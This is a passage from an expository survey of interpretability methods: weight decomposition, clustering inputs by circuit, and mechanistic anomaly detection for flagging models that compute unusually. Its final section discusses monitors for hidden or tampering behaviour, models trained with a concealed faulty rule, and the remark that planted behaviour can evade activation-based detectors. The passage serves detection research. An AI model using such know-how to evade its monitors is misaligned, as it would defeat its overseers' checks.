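The clearest difference was in feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, the number that the model used at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The third requirement explains the difference, because narrow copies of a general mechanism interfere with one another when masks leave several of them on, as the two copies of A did.

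A second measurement of splitting is less convincing. Among the latents in a small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs. But VPD's subcomponents don't match well between runs in general. When the researchers changed only the random seed, a subcomponent's write direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with its best match in another run, just below the 0.5 that counted as a close match. Many subcomponents would therefore have no close match, let alone two. Transcoders were more consistent, averaging 0.81 for per-layer and 0.61 for cross-layer ones.

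VPD recovers the same units less reliably when retrained than the method it is meant to improve on. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. If so, retraining can change the subcomponents while the number of live ones stays stable.

### Attention computations that span several heads

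Studies of attention usually treat each head as a unit, but VPD's subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer. A head determines how much one token attends to another by comparing a query, computed from the first token, with a key, computed from the second. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs, each with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent.

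In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single pair of subcomponents, both needed on more than 96% of tokens. The pair has substantial weights in several heads, which a researcher who treated each head as a unit could miss. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in that layer had no visible effect on average attention.

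They also found a more selective mechanism. One query subcomponent responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually necessary only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". In "she is", it is active but unnecessary. It pairs with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and the other mainly for "there", and these pairs act mostly in one head and more weakly in another. The importance scores pick out a smaller group of sentences than the activations, which alone would suggest a general detector of linking verbs. This is useful when looking for a mechanism that the network uses rarely.

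### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent is a real part of the computation, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responds to other colons. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

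They compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The hand edit needed no further training, so it may be useful when examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit would work.

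### Combining explanations of single inputs

VPD avoids averaging over inputs by listing the subcomponents that each input needs. To describe the whole network, a researcher has to combine these lists. Suppose one input needs the set S₁ and another needs S₂. If the third requirement holds, a network containing both sets should give nearly the right output on both inputs, because the extra subcomponents are harmless. A researcher could combine the lists for more and more inputs this way without losing mechanisms that only a few inputs need. The combined list would include both connection a and the rarely used connection b from the worked example at the start.

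The lists combine correctly only if the subcomponents left out of them are unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on "The princess lost", after which their model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicted "her" with all the others turned off, and found six. Four carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two detect the verb and suggest that a pronoun will follow. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But with adversarial masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005.

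A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under such masks was 0.443. The six subcomponents do form a real pathway, since they also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they leave out the computations that suppress other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits probably have the same fault, because researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it at once.

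The full decomposition also has this fault, to a lesser degree. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the adversarial masks, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents changes the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition must be for its explanations to make sense. They suggest that withstanding the ablations researchers actually want to perform may be enough, and that failures on a few inputs may do little harm. But those few inputs may be the important ones for someone looking for rare mechanisms.

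### Rare mechanisms

The frequency penalty only weakly favours giving a rare mechanism its own subcomponent. Suppose a common mechanism and a rare one share a rank-one subcomponent that the network needs on 1,000 tokens, 990 for the common mechanism and 10 for the rare one. Separating them lowers the penalty by about 79, from about 9,967 to 9,888. Separating two mechanisms needed on 500 tokens each would lower it by about 1,000. The saving per use of the rare mechanism is larger, about 8 compared with 1, but training responds to the total saving.

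Each batch in the experiment contained 32,768 tokens, so a still rarer mechanism, needed on one token in a million, would appear in about one batch in 31. The other 30 would provide no incentive to split it off. But the whole training run covered about 13 billion tokens, which would include about 13,000 uses of the mechanism. VPD also left most of its available subcomponents unused, so a rare mechanism wouldn't have to compete with common ones for a place, as it does in a small dictionary.

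Even if VPD isolates a very rare mechanism, the analysis may discard it. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on one token in two million would fall below the cutoff for being alive. Lowering the cutoff would also let in subcomponents that fire slightly for no apparent reason, which Bushnaq and colleagues say is common. They automatically labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, because the rest produced too few examples for a reliable description.

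The training data also have to contain inputs that use the mechanism. If they don't, its weights are still part of the sum, but nothing in the loss separates them from the others. Suppose input b never occurred in the example with two mechanisms. Then W could equally well be the sum of these two tables:

| | First row | Second row | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
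| D | 1, −1 | −3, 3 | (0, 0) | (2, −6) |

Both have rank one, and input a needs only C, so this split meets all four requirements on the data. But input b needs both tables, and neither is B. If the data included a few b inputs, A and B would be the better split, because each input would need only one of them.

A researcher who already has examples of a rare behaviour can run the decomposition on those alone. Christensen and Smith tried this with SPD on GPT-2 Small, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were specific to Bryant's first and last names, and one was specific to "Woods". When they suppressed the directions for one athlete in the original model, it became much less likely to name his sport but about as likely as before to name the other athlete's. With the golf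 directions suppressed, the model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous golfer, so they had disrupted the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to a dataset of only two sentences, so training can use the spare subcomponents to build a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't have. Christensen and Smith discouraged this by replacing only some of the layers at a time, which stops the decomposed model from relying on invented parts in other layers.

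### Scale and other limits

Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the circuit studies used, has about 120 times as many parameters as the largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The network that predicts importances adds to the compute required. Based on the dimensions they give, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. They expect larger models to need larger predictors, and possibly more steps to find good adversarial masks. To reduce compute, they suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data, though this would reveal only the subcomponents relevant to that subset.

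The clustering algorithm groups subcomponents only if the network needs them at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens, such as the copying mechanism in Christensen and Smith's toy transformer.

VPD also doesn't yet explain how subcomponents work together. Bushnaq and colleagues draw diagrams for single prompts, using gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another. The diagrams don't describe the function that connects the two, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. That function is hardest to find inside the MLPs, where many subcomponents feed the same neurons and their effects don't simply add. A subcomponent with few weights and a clear label could still take part in a complicated computation there, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

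## Sorting inputs by the computation they use

Attribution methods and weight decompositions both produce a list of parts for each input. To find out whether a task involves several mechanisms, a researcher still has to decide which inputs have similar enough lists to count as using the same mechanism. Researchers can do this by eye for a handful of inputs, but they use clustering algorithms for hundreds or thousands.

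### The recipe

Most of these methods have the same four steps:

1. Run the network on each input and record a vector of internal quantities, such as one attribution score for each connection.
2. Choose a distance, which measures how different two vectors are.
3. Run a clustering algorithm to group inputs whose vectors are close together.
4. Test the groups by intervention, for example by finding a circuit for one group and checking whether it also works on the others.

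Without the last step, the groups are little evidence that the inputs use different mechanisms, because many clustering algorithms will divide any dataset, including one in which every input uses the same mechanism.

The choice of vector determines what "the same computation" means:

| Vector | Two inputs are close if |
|---|---|
| Relevance of each part of the input | the same parts of the input matter |
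| Activations of chosen neurons | the same neurons are active |
| Gradient for each weight | the same small changes to the weights would improve both outputs |
| Attribution score for each connection | the same connections contribute |
| Signals between components | the same components pass on the same information |

These definitions can give different results. A model might use the same attention heads to answer a question in English and in French but pass different information between those heads. The two inputs would then be close if the vector listed connections and far apart if it listed signals.

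The distance matters too. A common choice is the Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of connections, A and B, that two inputs use:

distance = 1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

Suppose two inputs use 99 connections each and have 98 in common. Together they use 100, so the distance is 1 − 98/100 = 0.02. They look almost identical, even if the two connections they don't share determine the answer. Weighting connections by their attribution scores would separate these inputs better, but it could also separate inputs on which the same mechanism acts with different strength.

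### Early versions

Researchers used this method on image networks before language models. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) clustered relevance maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. The clusters revealed that one classifier relied on a source tag in some of the photographs.

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (*NeuCEPT*, 2022) clustered the activations of the neurons that carry the most information about a network's prediction. To test the method, they tried to build a network with known mechanisms. They trained a small network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, then retrained it only to tell odd digits from even ones. They expected it to keep handling each digit separately, so its "even" answers should come from five mechanisms. The clusters matched the original digits best when the number of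 clusters was set to five. The match was weaker in a network trained only to tell odd from even from the start.

NeuCEPT also sorted a medical network's diagnoses by reliability. Of all the chest X-rays in which the network detected pneumonia, 60.6% really showed it. In one cluster of 180 X-rays the figure was 91.3%, and in another of 150 it was 36.7%. Heat maps suggested that the network had based the unreliable diagnoses on the edges of the image instead of the lungs.

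*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) clusters a language model's predictions using gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a given token.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues applied the recipe to circuits and called the result Data-driven Circuit Discovery. They began by showing what can go wrong without it. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks, found one circuit for the mixture, and tested it on each task separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such pair was addition ("10 + 50 =") and recalling which object is in a box:

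| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, which suggests that the tasks rely on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit works on both, so someone who didn't know that the dataset contained two tasks could conclude from its faithfulness that the model used one mechanism throughout.

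The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. It does better on the box task than the circuit found using that task alone, so ranking connections by their average score evidently doesn't find the best circuit of a given size.

Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair with their main scoring method, and in GPT-2 when they measured the scores by direct ablation. The pattern can fail with a cruder gradient method. With that method, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, so it had almost entirely lost the mechanism for boxes.

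Their closest test of a rare mechanism was mixing two tasks in unequal proportions. Llama's mixed circuits usually still worked on a task that made up only 10% of the data, and the composition of the mixed circuits helps explain why. At every proportion from 10% to 90%, each task contributed connections that were missing from the other task's own circuit, and these made up at least 2.8% of the mixed circuit, or at least 1,400 connections in a circuit of 50,000. Averaging had therefore kept at least part of the minority mechanism, but one could not tell from the mixed circuit which connections belonged to that mechanism or which inputs used it.

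### Testing whether circuits transfer

Mixing two tasks is artificial. A more realistic test is the earlier comparison of circuits for variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared those that differed in one respect, such as the number of people in the sentence. To test whether the circuit for variant i works on variant j, they calculated

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

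Here f is faithfulness, C is a variant's circuit, and D is that variant's set of test prompts. The shortfall is how much faithfulness drops when another variant's circuit is used instead of the variant's own. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts.

These are the seven pairs, out of 136, that failed in both directions:

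| Model | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Shortfall, 1 → 2 (points) | Shortfall, 2 → 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names | Letters | 27.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names | Letters | 7.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | Letters | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three people | Extra sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third box | Eighth box | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fourth box | Eighth box | 30.1 | 5.9 |
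| Llama-3.1-8B | First box | Eighth box | 39.0 | 18.1 |

The first four rows are versions of the Mary-and-John task. "Letters" means that "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names. This change caused failures in both directions in all three models. The last three rows compare questions about different positions in a list of eight boxes.

These failures are much milder than those between addition and boxes. In 13 of the 14 transfers, the transferred circuit still recovered more than half of the model's behaviour, and in one it recovered 96%. The two circuits in each pair also shared many connections, with a Jaccard similarity (one minus the distance) between 0.30 and 0.48. Random circuits of the same size would score about 0.03. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data scored only 0.58, so much of the difference between circuits comes from the choice of prompts.

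That also makes the smallest failures weaker evidence. The resampling changed the test prompts but kept the circuit fixed, so it didn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers found the circuit again from different prompts. The 5.9-point shortfall in the table barely exceeded its noise estimate of 5.3. The larger shortfalls are better evidence, especially those involving the eighth box.

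### Clustering attribution scores

In these experiments, Rai and colleagues already knew which prompts belonged to which variant. Their clustering method, DCD-Cluster, tries to find the groups without labels:

1. It calculates an attribution score for every connection on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, it finds the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. It replaces those scores with 1 and all others with 0.
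3. It compresses each of these long vectors to 20 numbers, using principal component analysis (PCA).
4. It groups the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest.
5. It averages the original scores within each group to find one circuit per group.

Rai and colleagues then tested each circuit on new prompts. For comparison, they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found circuits for those groups.

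When the method sorted mixtures of several tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits for repeated sequences worked on new sequence prompts and scored close to zero on nearly all Mary-and-John prompts, while the Mary-and-John circuits did the reverse. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

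This was an easy test, because sorting the prompts by their wording would also separate the tasks. Other results suggest that the method doesn't just follow wording. In the box task, each cluster contained similar numbers of lists punctuated with commas and lists punctuated with full stops.

The seven pairs in the table above are a harder test. DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven, placing all of the Mary-and-John prompts and between 87% and 99% of the box prompts in a cluster dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits gave weaker results. In four pairs, circuits from different clusters clearly worked on different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was fainter. The random groups also showed a boundary between the variants in two pairs, so a researcher who saw such a boundary in one dataset couldn't be sure that it came from the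 clustering.

For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than the random ones. Many of those pairs may share a mechanism, which would explain the result. If they don't, the method can't yet detect the difference.

In both larger models, questions about the first and last boxes formed their own clusters, while questions about the middle boxes were spread across the remaining clusters. This fits the earlier finding that models rely mainly on position at the ends of a list and combine it with other mechanisms in between. K-means assigns each prompt to exactly one cluster, so it can't represent a gradual change in the mixture of mechanisms.

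### How many clusters to ask for

K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. If K is too small, a rare mechanism is merged into a larger group. If K is too large, one mechanism is split across several groups, and the circuit for each group is less reliable because it comes from fewer prompts.

For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose K with the gap statistic, which measures how much more tightly the data cluster at each K than artificial data spread evenly over the same range. The comparison is needed because adding clusters always makes groups tighter, even in evenly spread data. The method selects the smallest K whose gap is about as large as the gap at K + 1.

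The number of clusters depended on the clustering method. Rai and colleagues tried three algorithms, and ran one of them, k-means, with two ways of compressing the vectors. These four combinations produced 6, 7, 7 and 12 clusters on the same GPT-2 mixture, which contained six variants of two tasks. On the Qwen mixture, which contained eight variants, they produced 7, 8, 12 and 13.

The gap statistic was less useful within single tasks, where it typically chose about 10 clusters for datasets that contained only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the true number of variants in these experiments, including the test on the seven pairs. They didn't give the method each prompt's variant label, but a researcher looking for unknown mechanisms wouldn't even know the number of variants. They describe choosing K automatically as an open problem.

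One way to avoid guessing the number of clusters, K, is to start with too many, test each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts, and merge the groups whose circuits work on each other's prompts. This still requires choosing how large a shortfall to tolerate.

### Tracing each prompt separately

DCD-Cluster describes a prompt by the connections that matter, but the same connection can carry different information in different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that includes this information in the circuit. ACC++ traces a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying what makes each attention head attend where it does.

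A head's score for attending from token d to token s, before the head converts its scores into weights, is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, splits Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ. The score then becomes a sum:

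score = Σ σₖ (uₖ · x_d)(vₖ · x_s)

The residual stream x_d is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score divides further into one term for each pair of component and direction. Franco and colleagues call each pair a candidate signal. For example, suppose only one direction matters, with σ = 1 and v · x_s = 3. If an earlier head adds 2 to u · x_d and an MLP adds 1, the score is 9, and the head's signal contributes 6 of that.

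ACC++ builds the circuit backwards from the answer:

1. It starts with the components that directly affect the right answer's score.
2. For each attention head among them, it ranks the candidate signals by their estimated effect on how strongly the head attends to the chosen token.
3. It removes the signals in that order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The signals it had to remove become the head's inputs in the circuit.
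4. It repeats this for the attention heads that sent those signals.

The method needs only one run of the network and no corrupted prompt. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method.

Franco and colleagues traced prompts that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of connections labelled with their directions, calculated the Jaccard distance between each pair of circuits, and built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups. This method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, but a researcher still has to choose the height at which to cut the tree.

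The prompts varied in wording and in whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In GPT-2 Small, the tree split cleanly by name order and showed no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the tree formed more numerous, smaller clusters based on wording.

The two GPT-2 clusters use the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, but it receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose automated description is "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies instead on more general cues about repeated structure. The descriptions are less certain than the clusters, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In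 a sample of GPT-2 signals, 63% had a description that fitted significantly better than chance.

Results from Rai and colleagues agree in part. In GPT-2, their circuit for prompts with the correct name second scored 0.55 on prompts with the correct name first, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found for those prompts. The circuit for prompts with the correct name first scored only 0.52 on prompts with the correct name second, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found for those prompts. This pair is therefore ambiguous under the transfer test, because it transfers only one way. DCD-Cluster also separated most of the GPT-2 prompts by name order, but in the two larger models it put both orders in one cluster. The split may therefore be a property of GPT-2 rather than of the task.

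Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits used largely the same components in every language, but the signals were often specific to one language. The circuits clustered first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Clustering on components alone would have hidden the split by language. The clusters alone don't show whether different signals that produce the same answer through the same heads count as different mechanisms.

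When an MLP sends a signal to a head, ACC++ records the signal but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it. It could therefore assign the same circuit to two prompts that differ only in those earlier steps. This would be a serious limitation for arithmetic, where the MLPs produce the answer.

### Why common groups crowd out rare ones

Rai and colleagues and Franco and colleagues both used groups of similar size. The smallest group in Rai and colleagues' mixtures was one variant out of 13, about 8% of the prompts. Neither study shows what happens to a mechanism that appears on 1% of inputs, and there are mathematical reasons to expect both k-means and PCA to handle such a mechanism poorly.

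K-means chooses its centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each input to its nearest centre. Suppose that 990 inputs use a common mechanism and lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, while 10 inputs use a rare mechanism and all lie at 20. With two clusters, k-means could separate the mechanisms or cut the common group in half:

| Clusters | Cost within the common group | Cost of the rare inputs | Total |
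|---|---|---|---|
| Common, rare | 8,250 | 0 | 8,250 |
| Lower half, upper half plus rare | 2,063 | 1,532 | 3,595 |

The second option has less than half the total of the first, even though the rare inputs are far from all the others, because small differences among 990 inputs add up to more than a large difference for 10. The result would change only if the rare group lay beyond about 32.

With three clusters, k-means would isolate the rare group in this example. But real inputs vary in many ways. If the common inputs were spread just as widely in a second, unrelated direction, isolating the rare group would take five clusters, and each further direction would raise the number. The gap statistic may not help choose the number of clusters, because adding a cluster for so few inputs changes the total within-cluster sum of squares only slightly.

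PCA can remove the rare group before k-means starts, because it keeps the directions with the greatest variance, and a direction in which only a few inputs differ has little variance. Suppose each vector consists of ones and zeros, as in DCD-Cluster, and the 10 rare inputs use 50 connections that no other input uses. Each of those connections has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. All 50 vary together, so the variance in their shared direction is 50 × 0.0099 = 0.495.

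Suppose half of the prompts begin with "While" and half with "Then", and the choice of word changes just two connections. The variance in that direction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. PCA would therefore rank a two-connection difference in wording above a 50-connection difference in mechanism. If the data contain 20 unrelated differences like the one in wording, PCA with 20 directions discards the rare mechanism, and the 10 inputs that use it are mixed in with the others.

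A researcher could keep more directions, or divide each connection's values by their standard deviation so that rare connections count as much as common ones. Rescaling would also amplify noise, since a connection that appears in one of 1,000 prompts because of a noisy score would count as much as one that appears in half of them.

### Clustering by density

Density-based clustering finds regions where many inputs lie close together, without needing the number of clusters in advance. The best-known algorithm, DBSCAN, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of inputs. If at least that many inputs lie within the radius of an input, they belong to the same cluster, which grows through neighbours that also meet the minimum. DBSCAN treats inputs that no cluster reaches as outliers.

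In the example on the line, a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of 5 would produce two clusters, the 990 common inputs and the 10 rare ones. The size of the common group no longer matters, because DBSCAN doesn't add up errors over the whole dataset. It also doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

DBSCAN instead needs a radius and a minimum number of inputs within it, and poor choices of these can cause similar errors. A minimum of 20 makes all 10 rare inputs outliers, and a radius above 10 merges them with the common group. If the rare inputs were spread as widely as the common ones, instead of lying at one point, they would be about a hundred times less dense. A radius small enough to keep the common inputs in distinct clusters might then leave every rare input as an outlier. DBSCAN can therefore find a small group only if the group is compact. It can also merge two real groups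 if a chain of intermediate inputs connects them.

Finding rare mechanisms also requires a large sample. To collect about five examples of a mechanism that occurs on one input in a million, a researcher would need five million inputs and an attribution vector for each. Comparing every pair of vectors would take about 12.5 trillion calculations.

### Sorting the inputs of one feature

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) reduces the amount of data by studying one transcoder latent at a time. Its method, CircuitLens, sorts the inputs that activate the latent by what caused it to fire. Researchers usually describe a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs mostly come from one common pattern, the description leaves out the other patterns, which is the averaging problem on a smaller scale.

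CircuitLens first chooses 100 inputs for each latent. It divides the activations into 20 bins by strength and favours inputs from bins that contain few. Under its formula, a bin with 10,000 times as many inputs as another has only about 2.5 times the total weight. This helps to include inputs that activate the latent at unusual strengths, but not those where a rare mechanism activates it at an ordinary strength, because they fall into a crowded bin.

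For each chosen input, CircuitLens lists the earlier latents and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. For heads, it also records how far back in the text they attended. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity between the lists and clusters them with DBSCAN.

In Gemma-2-2B, latents in the first layer averaged 1.05 clusters each, as one would expect if they mostly respond to single tokens. Latents in layer 7 averaged 4.5, and those in layers 12 and 21 averaged just under 3. Many latents therefore seem to fire for several different reasons. But Golimblevskaia and colleagues think some clusters are variations within one circuit, and better settings might merge them.

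A latent with several clusters can still have a single role, because the network can activate it by different routes. For example, one latent in layer 12 fires on words with no obvious theme. Researchers traced the attention heads that contributed and found that the words all referred to something definite or already mentioned, with markers such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter" nearby.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated CircuitLens mainly by the quality of the descriptions it produced. Far fewer of its descriptions were too unclear for a language model to write new text that activated the latent, compared with descriptions based on activations alone. They didn't do the last step of the recipe, which is to ablate one cluster's circuit and check whether the other clusters' inputs still activate the latent, so the clusters are still hypotheses about different mechanisms.

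The method also discards some of the evidence for rare mechanisms. Before clustering, it removes any latent or head that contributes on less than a set share of the inputs, because such contributors are usually noise. If the cutoff were 5%, a mechanism behind three of the 100 inputs would lose every component that distinguished it. Those inputs would then join a common cluster or become outliers. Some latents had only outliers and no clusters, and layer 12 had the largest share of these. An outlier could be the one sampled input that uses a rare mechanism, or an ordinary input with noisy attribution scores, and clustering alone can't distinguish the two.

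## Flagging inputs that are processed unlike trusted ones

In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), researchers compare each new input with a set of trusted inputs and flag any that the model seems to process differently. The trusted set gives them a standard for normal processing, which a clustering algorithm lacks even though it can leave an input outside all of its groups. In principle, MAD can flag a mechanism the first time the model uses it, without anyone understanding what the mechanism does.

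### A diamond in a vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center set out the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In every trusted case, the cameras keep showing a diamond because the diamond is still there. On a new input, the model predicts the same pictures, but the computation behind them differs because this time a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

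ARC plans to use the model's weights and the trusted inputs to explain why the model predicts a steady picture of a diamond. If that explanation doesn't account for the prediction on a new input, the researcher flags the input. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, so it can flag an ordinary input that the model processes abnormally and accept a strange one that it processes normally.

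Let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary within the trusted set.

A model may make the same prediction for many reasons, and the trusted set may contain a few bad cases. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad explanation. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might be the complete set of good reasons. ARC's rule flags a new input if at least one such set fails to account for it.

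Suppose reason A accounts for 70% of the trusted cases, reason B for 29.9% and reason C for 0.1%, and ε is 1%. Only two sets of reasons cover at least 99% of the cases: A with B, and all three together. An input that depends on B passes, because both sets contain B. The rule flags an input that depends on C, because one of the sets leaves C out. C might be tampering or something harmless.

The rule thus treats any sufficiently rare mechanism as suspect, even one that occurs in the trusted set. ARC gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important kinds of reasoning lead the model to predict that objects stay where they are. If ε is one in a billion, the rule can't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

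### Finding the explanation

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three challenges for the plan: defining "explanation" (which ARC was still working on), finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular output occurs because of a particular explanation. ARC saw finding explanations as the main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to expect that to be feasible.

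David Matolcsi (2025) describes further obstacles in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the most basic being that nobody has a working MAD algorithm of this kind, or even a clear idea of what one would look like. He used to work at ARC, which recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its research plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he adds that a researcher with limited computing power has to decide which parts of a model's behaviour most need explaining, and that nobody knows how to do this.

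ARC often studied an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model's answers are treated as correct. A faster model has learned to give the same answers, and the detector has to flag inputs where the fast model departs from them, without running the slow one. This version defines what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes anomalies easier to find. He compares a strong chess program with one that examines every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the parts of one computation to the parts of the other.

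ARC's agenda has since changed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post on ARC's website, notes that Matolcsi's posts don't reflect much of what its author now considers central. Other researchers have built detectors that compare measurements from a new input with measurements from trusted ones, without explaining the model's behaviour.

### Distances between activations

The simplest detectors record a layer's activations for every trusted input and measure how far a new input's activations lie from them. Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance, d, adjusts for this:

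d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the list of average activations over the trusted set. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies across that set and how much each pair varies together.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Across the trusted set, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The formula then becomes d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36, and two new inputs might give these results:

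| Input | Activations | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Q | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Q is closer to the average than P, and neither of Q's activations is unusual alone. But the two activations usually rise and fall together, and in Q they have opposite signs, so Q has the larger Mahalanobis distance.

The distance doesn't depend on whether the model uses a direction to produce its output. A text on a new topic could be far from the trusted set even if the model answers it in the usual way. An unusual mechanism that barely changes the layer's activations would also go undetected. People who plant hidden behaviour in a model can deliberately evade activation-based detectors.

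### Tests on quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many such detectors for the research group EleutherAI. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on simple questions that came with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it was Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, and the detectors had to flag Bob's.

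With only two names, a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. In almost every dataset, the extra names made detection harder or no easier.

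They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal input. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average over all their detectors on five datasets, with the best result in brackets:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
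| Population of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
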